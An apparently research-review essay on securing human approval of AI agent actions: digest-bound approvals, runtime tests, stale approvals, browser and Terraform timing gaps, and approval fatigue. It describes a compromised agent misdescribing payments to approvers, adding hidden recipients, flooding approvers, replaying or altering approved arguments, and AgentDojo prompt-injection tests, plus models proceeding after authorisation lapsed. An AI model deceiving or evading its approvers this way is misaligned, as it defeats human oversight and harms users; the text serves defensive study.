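Adding one zero produces a different digest, *h′*. The gateway compares it with *h*, reports a mismatch and pays nothing. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway pays the stored 80 euros. The gateway refuses if the agent sends the identifier again, because the approval is used up.

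The design combines both classical remedies for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws by acting on a stored object and using up the approval in one step. It also avoids OpenClaw's error with the trimmed spaces. The gateway also converts the request to a standard form, but it runs that form, so anything the conversion removes doesn't run.

### Microsoft's design and two payment prompts

Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented digest-bound approval. One of the two closest designs they name is part of Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. A June 2026 design record, ADR 0030, specifies that the toolkit hashes the whole action in a standard form, marks each approval as used when the action runs, and refuses anything it can't validate. It also keeps a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected.

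A language model's output can't count as a human approval in this design. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026) had already kept language models out of policy decisions during enforcement so that those decisions wouldn't depend on how a prompt is worded.

In the researchers' tests, Microsoft's toolkit rejected arguments that changed after approval, and they call it the strongest outside design they tried. It had a minor problem: it writes some decimal numbers the way Python does, so a checker in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. That mismatch would block a valid action but wouldn't let a wrong one through.

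The larger differences are outside the digest. ASU has the approver's device sign the action, but Microsoft's design doesn't. It also leaves whoever builds the product to display the prompt, choose a separate machine for approvals and limit requests. In one test, it accepted 50 pending requests. A company that adopts Microsoft's design can reliably compare the approved action with the executed one, but still has to make sure the approver sees the right action.

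An approval can fix the right field in place but display a different one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a signed payment instruction to the merchant's identifier, but its sample card displays a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same.

The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user a question through a form. In the researchers' test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went through after the user's side accepted. The protocol's specification already tells developers not to use the form for sensitive requests and recommends opening a separate web page, which keeps the exchange away from the program that displays the form.

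### Ten runtimes in practice

Most developers get their approval gate from an agent runtime, a software package that runs the agent and can pause it while a person decides. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such packages, testing nine and reading the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval.

One study tested whether anyone who can resume a paused agent, or write to its saved data, could change what ran after approval. An approver's edits to the arguments before accepting didn't count as a failure, since the approver is entitled to make them. Of the eight approval mechanisms for which this could be measured, three resisted every change, one resisted some, and four failed.

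| Mechanism | What happened to the approved action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | It rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ | Passes |
| AutoGen, approval of code | It runs exactly the approved code | Passes |
| MCP Python SDK | The arguments stay on the server | Passes |
| Google ADK | It rejects mismatched confirmations, but someone who can write to the saved session can replace the arguments | Partial |
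| LangGraph | It runs whatever arguments the saved state contains on resuming | Fails |
| Agno | It runs whatever arguments the saved state contains on resuming | Fails |
| Pydantic AI | It runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies | Fails |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | A later script can alter arguments that an earlier one approved | Fails, with low severity |

Arun Kumar had already publicly reported Agno's weakness, listing versions up to 3.0.9 as affected. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested. That release did prevent an approved call from running twice when it was simply repeated.

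In five mechanisms, the record that an approval had been used lasted only as long as the saved run stayed intact, so restoring an earlier copy of the run made the action run again. The researchers could test seven mechanisms for floods of requests, and none limited the number pending. By their reading, no runtime produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

These results describe each package's default behavior, and a careful team can add the missing checks. They don't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which the researchers left out because they are proprietary. But a developer who adds a pause for approval may reasonably assume that the approved arguments will run unchanged, and that assumption was wrong in half of the measured cases.

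### The proof and its three assumptions

Tests can't show that a protocol has no failures, so the researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that can prove a security property of a protocol or find an attack that violates it. In the model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every tool call, sees every reply and signature, and can send the gateway any message, in any number of sessions.

Tamarin proved that an action runs only if the person approved that same action beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that a valid record requires a signature from the user's device over exactly that action. The single-use result holds without special assumptions. The proof that the person approved what ran needs three:

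- The person decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register the first passkey for an account.
- The page that asks for the signature shows the card for the action being signed.

The researchers removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found an attack each time. Without the first assumption, for example, the agent describes a payment of 500 as a payment of 5, and the person believes it. The device still signs the true amount, so the record would show that the person's key approved 500.

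The model has to assume that the page accurately shows what the passkey signs, because phones don't display this themselves. It also leaves out free text in standing approvals, and it can't be used to establish whether people read the card.

### Fifteen models as approvers

The experiments measure the benefit of binding separately from the benefit of a truthful card. In 27,108 scripted trials, a compromised agent tried one technique at a time. Replacing the action's arguments or using the approval twice worked every time when the approval didn't name the action, and never worked with ASU.

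Binding can't help if the person approves the wrong action. To test this, the researchers took 609 pairs of a user's task and a hostile instruction from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and had the agent describe the hostile action as the one the user wanted. Their simulated approver compared everything it saw with the task. When it saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% did, and all of those were actions the policy allowed without asking for approval.

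The 3% figure holds only if the approver reads the card. A second simulated approver, which accepted the agent's explanation whenever one appeared, let through 54% of the attacks even with the trusted card. Removing the explanation from the card reduced that to 5%.

Some agents now send approval requests to another AI model, so the researchers also tested 15 language models from nine vendors in that role. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, some of which looked a little suspicious. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, but all 15 refused when they saw the trusted card, which named both recipients.

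Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card, and every model did better with the card. The gap is mostly due to what the approver could know, because some descriptions contained no trace of the attack, so even a perfect judge could not have caught it. The catch rate with the card was lowest, at 88%, when the card plainly showed a wrong but plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

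The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the agent's description, but 16% when they read the card. Most of these refusals came from how the researchers built the test. They used dummy text such as "<report placeholder>" for the contents of messages, which the card displayed, and the models gave it as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The dummy text can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack counted as missed when the model mentioned the dummy text in refusing it. Still, a fuller card gives an approver more to object to, and in real use some of the objections will be mistaken.

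Showing only the most important fields also has a drawback. In a test with a simulated approver with imperfect attention and an agent that described its actions honestly, a card modeled on bank confirmations, with just the payee and the amount, let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The short card left out the text of an email and any extra recipients, which supports the doubt about applying dynamic linking to agents without changes.

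### What the second device and the request limits added

Signing on a phone made no measurable difference. A version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature, produced the same results as ASU in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The three exceptions came from standing approvals, which only the phone version offered.

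The phone may still be useful, because none of the experiments included an attacker who had taken over the computer's screen and could control what the card shows. The phone also produces the signature that an outsider can check. A team that isn't worried about screen takeover and doesn't need that signature could reasonably skip the phone and work on the card instead.

The effect of the standing approvals depended on the approver. In a test where the agent tried to reuse an approval for a new recipient, they cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for the approver with imperfect attention, because the gateway rejected the new recipient. For a careless approver, who sometimes accepts without reading, they raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

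An agent could still win approval by flooding the approver with requests. Without limits, this worked every time against the approver with imperfect attention. ASU's default settings allow one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and they lock the agent out after three refusals. Under the limits tested, floods still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. A digest can't prevent this, because the approver may give the wrong answer even when a request is correctly bound.

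No people took part in any of these experiments. The researchers chose how often the simulated approvers miss differences, assuming, for example, that a person overlooks a changed name in an email address one time in five. The figures for the 15 models were measured, but they don't show how often a tired person with a phone would notice the second recipient.

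## What happens when the surroundings change after approval

Binding an approval to exact arguments doesn't help if the reasons for it no longer hold when the action runs. For example, the shop might learn, before paying, that the supplier's invoice Clara approved was forged. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sorted 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on changed. Five cases are too few to show how common this is, and such failures are probably easy to overlook, because the log shows an approved action that ran as approved.

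Software can guard against changed surroundings by giving them a version number that changes whenever anything in them does, or by listing preconditions and checking them when the action runs. A version number requires no judgement about what matters, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to the approved action.

### A saved Terraform plan

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and changes servers, databases and networks as specified in text files. It keeps a record, called the state, of what it has built. The command `terraform plan` updates this information from the real resources, compares it with the text files and lists the changes it would make. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes a workflow in which a person reviews the plan before `terraform apply` carries it out.

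An operator can save the plan to a file, so that Terraform later applies the changes the reviewer read. Those changes make sense only relative to the state Terraform started from, so the file also records that state's lineage, a fixed identifier for the series of states it belongs to, and its serial number, which increases with each new snapshot. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a member replied that both values in the plan must exactly match those of the latest state.

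Suppose the shop's state has serial 17, and Ben and Clara both want to change something:

1. At 10:00, Ben plans a larger disk for the orders database. His file records serial 17.
2. At 10:10, Clara plans a new mail server. Her file also records serial 17.
3. At 11:00, a manager approves both plans.
4. At 11:05, Ben applies his plan. The serials match, so Terraform enlarges the disk and saves a new state with serial 18.
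5. At 11:10, Clara applies hers. Her file says 17 and the latest state says 18, so Terraform reports "Saved plan is stale" and builds nothing.

Clara's plan file has not changed since the manager approved it, but she has to make a new plan against serial 18 and get that approved too. If Ben's plan had contained no changes, Terraform would not have saved a new snapshot, and Clara could have applied her plan. The forum user tested this and found that an apply without changes changed neither value. The test did not explain the stale-plan error that had prompted the user's question.

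In this example the refusal was unnecessary, because the mail server has nothing to do with the disk. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time, so that operators approve or dismiss plans in order. HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, automatically discards a saved plan if another run changes the state first. It may also discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

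The serial number also describes only Terraform's record. If somebody enlarges the disk by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial stays at 17 until Terraform next saves what it finds there. Engineers call this mismatch drift. AWS (2025) addressed drift in CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform. The standard preview compares the new configuration with the last one deployed and ignores drift. The newer preview also compares them with the actual infrastructure, so a reviewer can see that a deployment would undo somebody's manual repair. But it doesn't show any changes that somebody may make between the preview and the deployment.

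Terraform also checks its own version and those of its plugins, and stops with an error if someone upgrades any of them between plan and apply. However, it can't check whether the passwords used to make and apply a plan lead to the same cloud account, so the operator has to.

### Agents that read first and act later

An agent has the same problem within a single task. If Clara asks it to read the supplier's latest email and pay the amount stated there, it reads in one tool call and pays in another, and the supplier may send a correction in between. In *Mind the Gap* (August 2025), Lilienthal and Hong tried to measure how many ordinary tasks have this structure.

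They started from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which simulate banking, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and office work. They removed the tasks about hostile instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the reference sequence of calls for each task by hand, and labelled the task vulnerable if an earlier call read something and a later call assumed it was still the same. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable, meaning that a change at the wrong moment could spoil the task, not that such a change is likely.

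The researchers tested three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the agent's main model. The first rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it, for example to ask for a fresh check right before acting. It reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. They suspect that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of plan.

The second countermeasure is a monitor. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of all the tools and marks the ordered pairs that could form a risky check and use. While the agent works, the monitor compares the agent's calls with the marked pairs, then stops the agent and alerts the user before a risky pair is complete. It recognised 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences, but only 14% in the sequences the agent produced. Tool descriptions evidently aren't enough, since the same two calls can be risky in one task and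 harmless in another.

The third countermeasure combines a risky pair of calls into one tool, so that the agent no longer pauses to reason between them. In the Slack tasks, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Something can still change in that gap, because the combined tool makes the two calls one after the other. To remove the gap entirely, the receiving service would have to check and act in a single step.

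With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. It is unclear why the starting figure was only 12% when hand labelling had found 55 vulnerable plans. The combined test used the monitor for detection, and 14% of 55 is about eight, or 12% of 66. If the 12% and 8% include only runs the monitor flagged, the real shares were much higher.

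The shorter gap is therefore the study's firmest result. Little work has followed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) classified 39 papers on running agents safely and found only two that were mainly about the gap between check and use.

### Web pages that change before the click

Agents that operate a web browser leave a longer gap. They look at a page, spend perhaps 5 to 15 seconds working out what to do, and then click or type, though the page may have changed in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages the researchers had built and five on real sites, including eBay and Google Sheets.

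In some cases the layout changed, so a different item appeared where the agent meant to click. In others the layout stayed the same but a value changed. For example, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. In the remaining cases something expired, such as a one-time password.

Seven of the agents failed all 14 cases. The other three handled the layout changes correctly because they identified a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. They still failed every case with a changed value or an expired code. This supports the distinction between an action and its surroundings, since an agent that identifies the button precisely will click "Buy" even if the ticket no longer costs $500.

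Some of these failures are mild. In two of the real cases, an agent failed if the share or Bitcoin price it reported had changed by the time it answered, which would also happen to most people reading a live price aloud. The purchases are a better guide to the danger, but the researchers tested those only on their own pages.

Their defence starts monitoring the page as soon as the agent looks at it. One standard browser function records changes to the page's elements and text, and another records changes in the size of visible elements. The defence ignores cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. Immediately before the agent acts, the defence checks both records. If both are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the defence cancels the action and notifies the user that the page has changed.

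The researchers added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI, and its failure rate fell from 100% to zero. They ran each case ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Telling the agent in its instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference, presumably because the agent got no new view of the page before acting. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle.

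A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action. In a further test, the researchers timed page changes to hit this gap and succeeded in 5 of 2,000 trials. Closing it completely would require support from the browser. They suggest, among other things, that an agent submit each action with a precondition, such as a digest of the relevant part of the page, and that the browser act only if the precondition still holds. GitHub and GitLab already do this for merges when a request includes the expected commit hash.

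The zero needs careful interpretation because the page changed in all 14 cases, so a check that cancels the action after any change was bound to do well. Cancelling counted as success even if the user never got the ticket or logged in. The researchers acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates would cause unnecessary interruptions on real sites, but they don't say how often.

### EffectMatch: approving an outcome

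For a database, software can do better than watch for any change. Zhang and colleagues, whose example of invoice 4711 appeared earlier, built a system called EffectMatch (September 2026) to handle it. The application approves an outcome instead of a command. Here the approved outcome *A* is a single change, with all other data to remain as it was:

*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

EffectMatch ties the approval to the current revision of the task's data, the agent's current plan and one execution. Blocklisting the vendor creates a new revision of the data, so the old approval no longer applies. If everything still matches, EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it makes any change.

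It then runs the agent's command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo as a whole. It locks the relevant tables first, so nobody else can change them during the comparison. While the transaction is open, EffectMatch records everything that has changed, including changes the agent never requested. Databases often contain triggers, rules that automatically make one change after another. Suppose a trigger also creates a notification. The observed outcome *E* is then:

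*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711}

*E* differs from *A*, so EffectMatch undoes both changes and records the rejection, which stops later steps from treating the invoice as paid. If *E* equals *A*, EffectMatch rechecks the conditions and, if they still hold, makes the change permanent. If it can't determine everything that changed, it doesn't treat the result as a match.

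The researchers specified the correct outcome in advance for 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task normally and with deliberate faults, such as a missing change or a refund that was one unit too high. EffectMatch saved the correct result in all 36 normal runs and rejected all 117 wrong results. A conventional safeguard, which discards the work when a tool reports an error, accepted all 117, because a wrong result often produces no error. On three database tasks, a rule that checked only the command accepted all 27 wrong results, which EffectMatch rejected.

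A larger test covered 206 tasks. EffectMatch kept the correct result in all 618 normal runs and saved no wrong ones, whereas the conventional safeguard lost 21 correct results because the agent had made an error and recovered from it during the run. The approved outcome came from an earlier correct run of the same task, so the test shows that EffectMatch enforces a known answer, but not where that answer would come from in practice.

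These numbers mostly concern unexpected results. In the test most relevant to stale approvals, the data had changed since approval. Direct execution went ahead in all 20 runs, as did a system that checked only the permitted arguments and resources. EffectMatch and a simpler workflow that checked the current data before acting both refused every time. A team worried only about stale approvals may therefore not need to compare outcomes, though the comparison adds protection against side effects that no check before execution can detect.

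The added time was small, with a median of about one millisecond on simulated business tasks. For one database operation, checking what the command could reach raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. In a test with live agents, the first version saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The researchers then corrected how EffectMatch finished a run and repeated the other three, which all succeeded.

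Defining the outcomes takes more work. The researchers wrote the rules for the 12 tasks by hand, and they chose tasks whose requests left nothing to clarify. They implemented only three of the 21 database tasks in one collection. Many of the others needed additional support, and some involved things the comparison doesn't cover, such as a new index or a permission policy.

### Approval that lapses with its reasons

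*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes applying the same thinking to an agent's general permissions. It describes a share-trading agent that passed its tests on the assumption of normal market conditions. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the agent's permissions shrink. The agent may then need a person's approval for each trade, although nobody has changed the rules or the agent.

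Each set of permissions has a number, called an epoch. Suppose the agent places an order in a queue under epoch 41. Its trading limit then falls, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the gateway rejects it because it has the old number, much as Terraform rejects Clara's plan. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, calls the failure this prevents "Workflow Authorization Drift". Its example is an agent that continues with an approved purchase after the user's spending limit falls.

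Shajari tested the design only with simulated trading. The gateway can reject an order only if the system has noticed the change in the market. All permissions also share a single epoch, so changing any one of them gives the whole set a new number and cancels even queued orders that the change doesn't affect.

### Which preconditions to list

For a more precise check, someone has to list the conditions the approval depends on. For Clara's payment, the conditions might be that the vendor isn't blocklisted, the account number is still the registered one, the invoice is unpaid and the budget covers it. An accountant could write most of these down, because companies have been paying invoices long enough to know what goes wrong.

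Ben's approval of the refund change is a harder case. It depended on customers being unable to open the refund page, but he may never have thought of this as a condition. The program's switch from cents to euros would have been even harder to anticipate. A list can cover the changes that people have learned to expect, and tests or a new review have to deal with the rest.

A time limit needs no list, but Shraga and colleagues found that an approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it still holds. When they reassessed every proposed adjustment eight simulation steps later, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4% in another. A 15-minute limit could therefore be needlessly strict for one system and far too loose for another. They recommend pairing each approval with an explicit rule for deciding whether it still holds when used, and a fallback for when it doesn't.

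Leaving the agent to notice changes works badly. Santos-Grueiro gave five models a rule about when they were authorised to act and then changed the facts. When told of the change in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while the Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by rereading the data. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out the action check for a complete and current justification. In the tests, the service refused actions that had lost their justification since an earlier successful check, but allowed those that had another valid justification.

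### False alarms in busy systems

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) proposes two measures for evaluating a gate. The invalid-commit rate is the share of no-longer-authorised actions that go through, and should be low. Valid retention is the share of still-authorised actions that go through, and should be high. The second measure is needed because a gate that refuses every action would have an invalid-commit rate of zero. The EffectMatch experiments report both kinds of result, but the browser study reports only the first.

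A whole-system version number can do badly on the second measure. Suppose the shop's shared record changes at random, on average once every ten minutes, and one change in ten affects Clara's action. If her approval waits 30 minutes, the chance that nothing at all has changed is *e*^(−3), or about 5%, while the chance that nothing relevant has changed is *e*^(−0.3), or about 74%. The version number would stop every invalid action, but it would let through only about 7% of the valid ones. With a one-minute wait, it would let through about 91% of them.

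The table shows what sets off an unnecessary refusal in each system, and what it can miss.

| System | What it compares | A harmless change that stops the action | A harmful change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | The serial number and lineage of the recorded state | Another operator's unrelated update | A resource edited by hand outside Terraform |
| Jiang and colleagues' browser check | Recorded changes to the page | A refreshed advertisement | A new price on the server that the page doesn't show yet |
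| EffectMatch | The revision of the task's data, then the outcome | An unrelated edit, if it creates a new revision | A fact that nobody included in the task's data |
| Shajari's epochs | The number of the agent's current set of permissions | A cut to a permission the action doesn't use | A market change that the monitoring doesn't report |

Recording which facts each approval depends on reduces unnecessary refusals. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a change to the surroundings invalidates only the authorisations that depend on what changed. The approval for Clara's mail server would then still be valid after Ben's change to a larger disk. But if Ben had changed the network the mail server was going to join, and nobody had recorded that dependency, her plan would go ahead and might fail, whereas Terraform's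 serial number check would have stopped it.

Terraform's developers have narrowed its warnings in a similar way. According to IBM, versions 0.15.4 to 1.1 listed every change Terraform detected that had been made outside it, while newer versions list only those directly related to what it is about to modify. If Terraform wrongly omits a relevant change, the reviewer won't see it in the plan, but the check for stale saved plans is unaffected.

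When a system refuses to proceed, the operator needs to know why. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user whose plan had become stale after a couple of days asked what had changed. Terraform had no direct way to compare two plans, and the suggested workaround was to print the old and new plans and compare the text.

### Effects that cannot be undone

EffectMatch can check an outcome before it becomes permanent only if the receiving system lets it hold the change back. Databases allow this, but many online services act as soon as they receive a request. For those services, EffectMatch rechecks the approval immediately before sending the request, then reads back what it can of the result. In a test on GitHub, someone else edited an issue's title, so the result EffectMatch read back differed from the expected one. EffectMatch detected the difference in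 all 40 runs and stopped the next step, but the edited title remained.

A different problem arises if the shop's computer sends a payment request and the connection drops before the reply arrives, because the bank may or may not have paid. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, as happened in the simplest systems the researchers tested. EffectMatch records the outcome as uncertain, doesn't resend the request, and holds back everything that depends on the payment until someone finds out whether the bank paid.

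Another approach is to delay external effects for as long as possible. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's emails and other external actions until it has checked the whole task against the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the rules in force. Until then, the system can discard the held actions and undo the agent's local changes. Once it has released an email, it can only keep a record or try to compensate for the effect.

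Compensation is also a new action. The approval for a mistaken payment doesn't cover asking the supplier to return it, and EffectMatch's rules require the application to authorise that request separately. The supplier may also refuse. It is therefore worth accepting more false alarms before releasing a payment or email than before making a database change that the system can still undo.

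## Whether asking again costs more attention than it protects

When a gate refuses a stale approval, a person usually has to review the work again. If most of these repeat reviews find nothing new, the reviewer may start approving without reading. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and OpenAI cited it when it declined to ask users again about changed project settings. But if nobody asks again, anything added after the approval goes unread. Which does more harm depends on how often approved work changes for the worse and how often a second review would catch it. Researchers have measured parts of this.

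### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Anthropic thinks the higher figure suggests that many users click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands.

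If most commands are safe, however, the approval rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 requested commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the requests, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. We can't tell the two apart without knowing how many requests should have been refused. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't accept everything. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another design.

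A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's AI reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits the fatigue argument, although Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved prompts fastest. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts per session would not have made them careful reviewers. They may have brought the habit of careless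 approval from their own work.

Real users may do better than this, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a product decision. It found a difference in the same direction among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

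Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off, an effect that approval rates don't measure. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

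### What 203 developers reported

People who skim permission prompts might still read code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked the same developers about both. In August and September 2026, they recruited 124 users of coding agents mainly through LinkedIn and 79 through Prolific, which finds paid survey participants. Half of the respondents used agents daily.

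The survey asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The types included reading secret files, running destructive commands and changing deployment settings. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. Among the other developers, the share was 67%. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference.

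These shares include anyone who often skimmed at least one of the seven types. For individual types, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness.

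The survey is limited because it relies on self-reports and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because many people finished implausibly fast. They didn't ask about lists of commands that users had approved in advance, and they note that quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. Some respondents may supervise in another way, since 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary.

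Most importantly for stale approvals, the survey didn't count requests. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review less closely as requests accumulate, but they leave this for future work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. If so, a long run of approvals is poor evidence of the lasting trust that the third view relies on.

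### How often approved code changes

Researchers have counted changes made after approval, but none of the studies below measures the size of those changes or whether they introduced defects. In *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues made the largest count, examining merged changes from four open-source projects that used Phabricator.

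| Project | Reviews | Author updated the code after acceptance | A reviewer requested changes after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 6,365 | 19% | 4% |
| FreeBSD | 14,820 | 16% | 1% |
| LLVM | 66,221 | 22% | 1% |
| Mozilla | 97,911 | 46% | 2% |

Late updates are therefore common. In a sample the researchers read, most were authors' attempts to improve the code or resolve merge conflicts. Phabricator keeps approvals by default, so often no reviewer had to look at the update, and those who didn't look couldn't object. That makes the low numbers in the last column weak evidence that the updates rarely did harm.

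*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports on a London start-up whose GitHub settings cancelled stale approvals. In less than three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 51 cases the author had rebased the branch or otherwise replaced its history, in 29 the author had merged the main branch into it, and in 26 there were new commits on top. The 80 dismissals in the first two groups can't all be counted as harmless, because a rewritten branch can also contain real edits.

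Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before they were merged. One engineer said approving again took "close to zero effort" when the diff was unchanged, and that such reviews added little. This weakens the complaint that asking again takes too much attention, but it also means that those second approvals protected very little.

The closest evidence on the size of changes covers the whole review. *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) found that between 66% and 73% of merge requests in four projects changed during review, and that up to 28% of those that changed had at least 200 modified lines. Many of these changes presumably came before approval, while reviewers were still asking for them.

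The code around a change can also change during review. Paixao and Maia, in *Rebasing in Code Review Considered Harmful*, studied 28,808 reviews from 11 projects, each with at least two versions of the change. On average, authors rebased in about 75% of a project's reviews. Other people's commits had meanwhile altered a median of 13 files and 385 lines. In about a third of the rebased reviews, those commits touched a file under review. Edits to the same file don't necessarily conflict, but such a rebase deserves more suspicion than one that only brings in changes to other files.

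Even for ordinary changes, it is uncertain whether less review means more defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) modelled defects in Qt, a toolkit for building applications. If a directory had two or more changes that reviewers had passed without discussion, the probability of defects after release was 42.3% higher. Yet in the model, review affected defects only indirectly, and a history of earlier defects was also a strong predictor. Some code may be prone to defects however people review it. Anyone who sets a rule for stale approvals therefore has to guess how often a change made after approval does harm.

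### A rule for asking again

A simple rule makes that guess explicit. Let *p* be the chance that the change is harmful, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *C* the cost of the review. It is worth asking again when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

The table applies this to two changes at the online shop. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Routine rebase, same diff | Edited deployment script |
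|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that Ben catches it (*q*) | 5% | 40% |
| Loss (*L*) | 20,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
| Expected loss prevented | 0.50 euros | 200 euros |
| Cost of Ben's review (*C*) | 5 euros | 15 euros |
| Ask again? | No | Yes |

Ben is unlikely to catch a problem after the rebase because his screen shows the lines he has already approved. He would have to catch half of the harmful cases for the review to pay for itself. Reviewing the deployment script again is worthwhile almost regardless of how attentive he is. If he did no better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, the review would still prevent 68 euros of expected loss and cost 15.

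Asking again after a rebase can be worthwhile if other people have edited the same file. Suppose their edits raise the chance of harm to 1 in 200, and Ben catches 20% of problems because the review page shows him the neighbouring edits. Asking him again then prevents 20 euros of expected loss, which is more than the 5 euros it costs. A gate could therefore keep approvals after most rebases and request a new one only when the new base changes the reviewed files.

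Fatigue adds to the cost of each question. Suppose the shop's programmers rebase 100 approved pull requests a month and edit the deployment script four times. If the 100 extra questions lower Ben's chance of catching a harmful script edit from 40% to 30%, each script review prevents 50 euros less harm on average. That adds up to 200 euros a month, or 2 euros per rebase question, which raises the cost of each question from 5 euros to 7. If the shop deployed more often, or fatigue affected Ben more, fatigue could add more than the original 5 euros.

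The burden of a repeat review should also include delay, which was most of the harm when a rebase cancelled five approvals at GitLab. The harm from skipping that review should include only what tests and other safeguards wouldn't stop.

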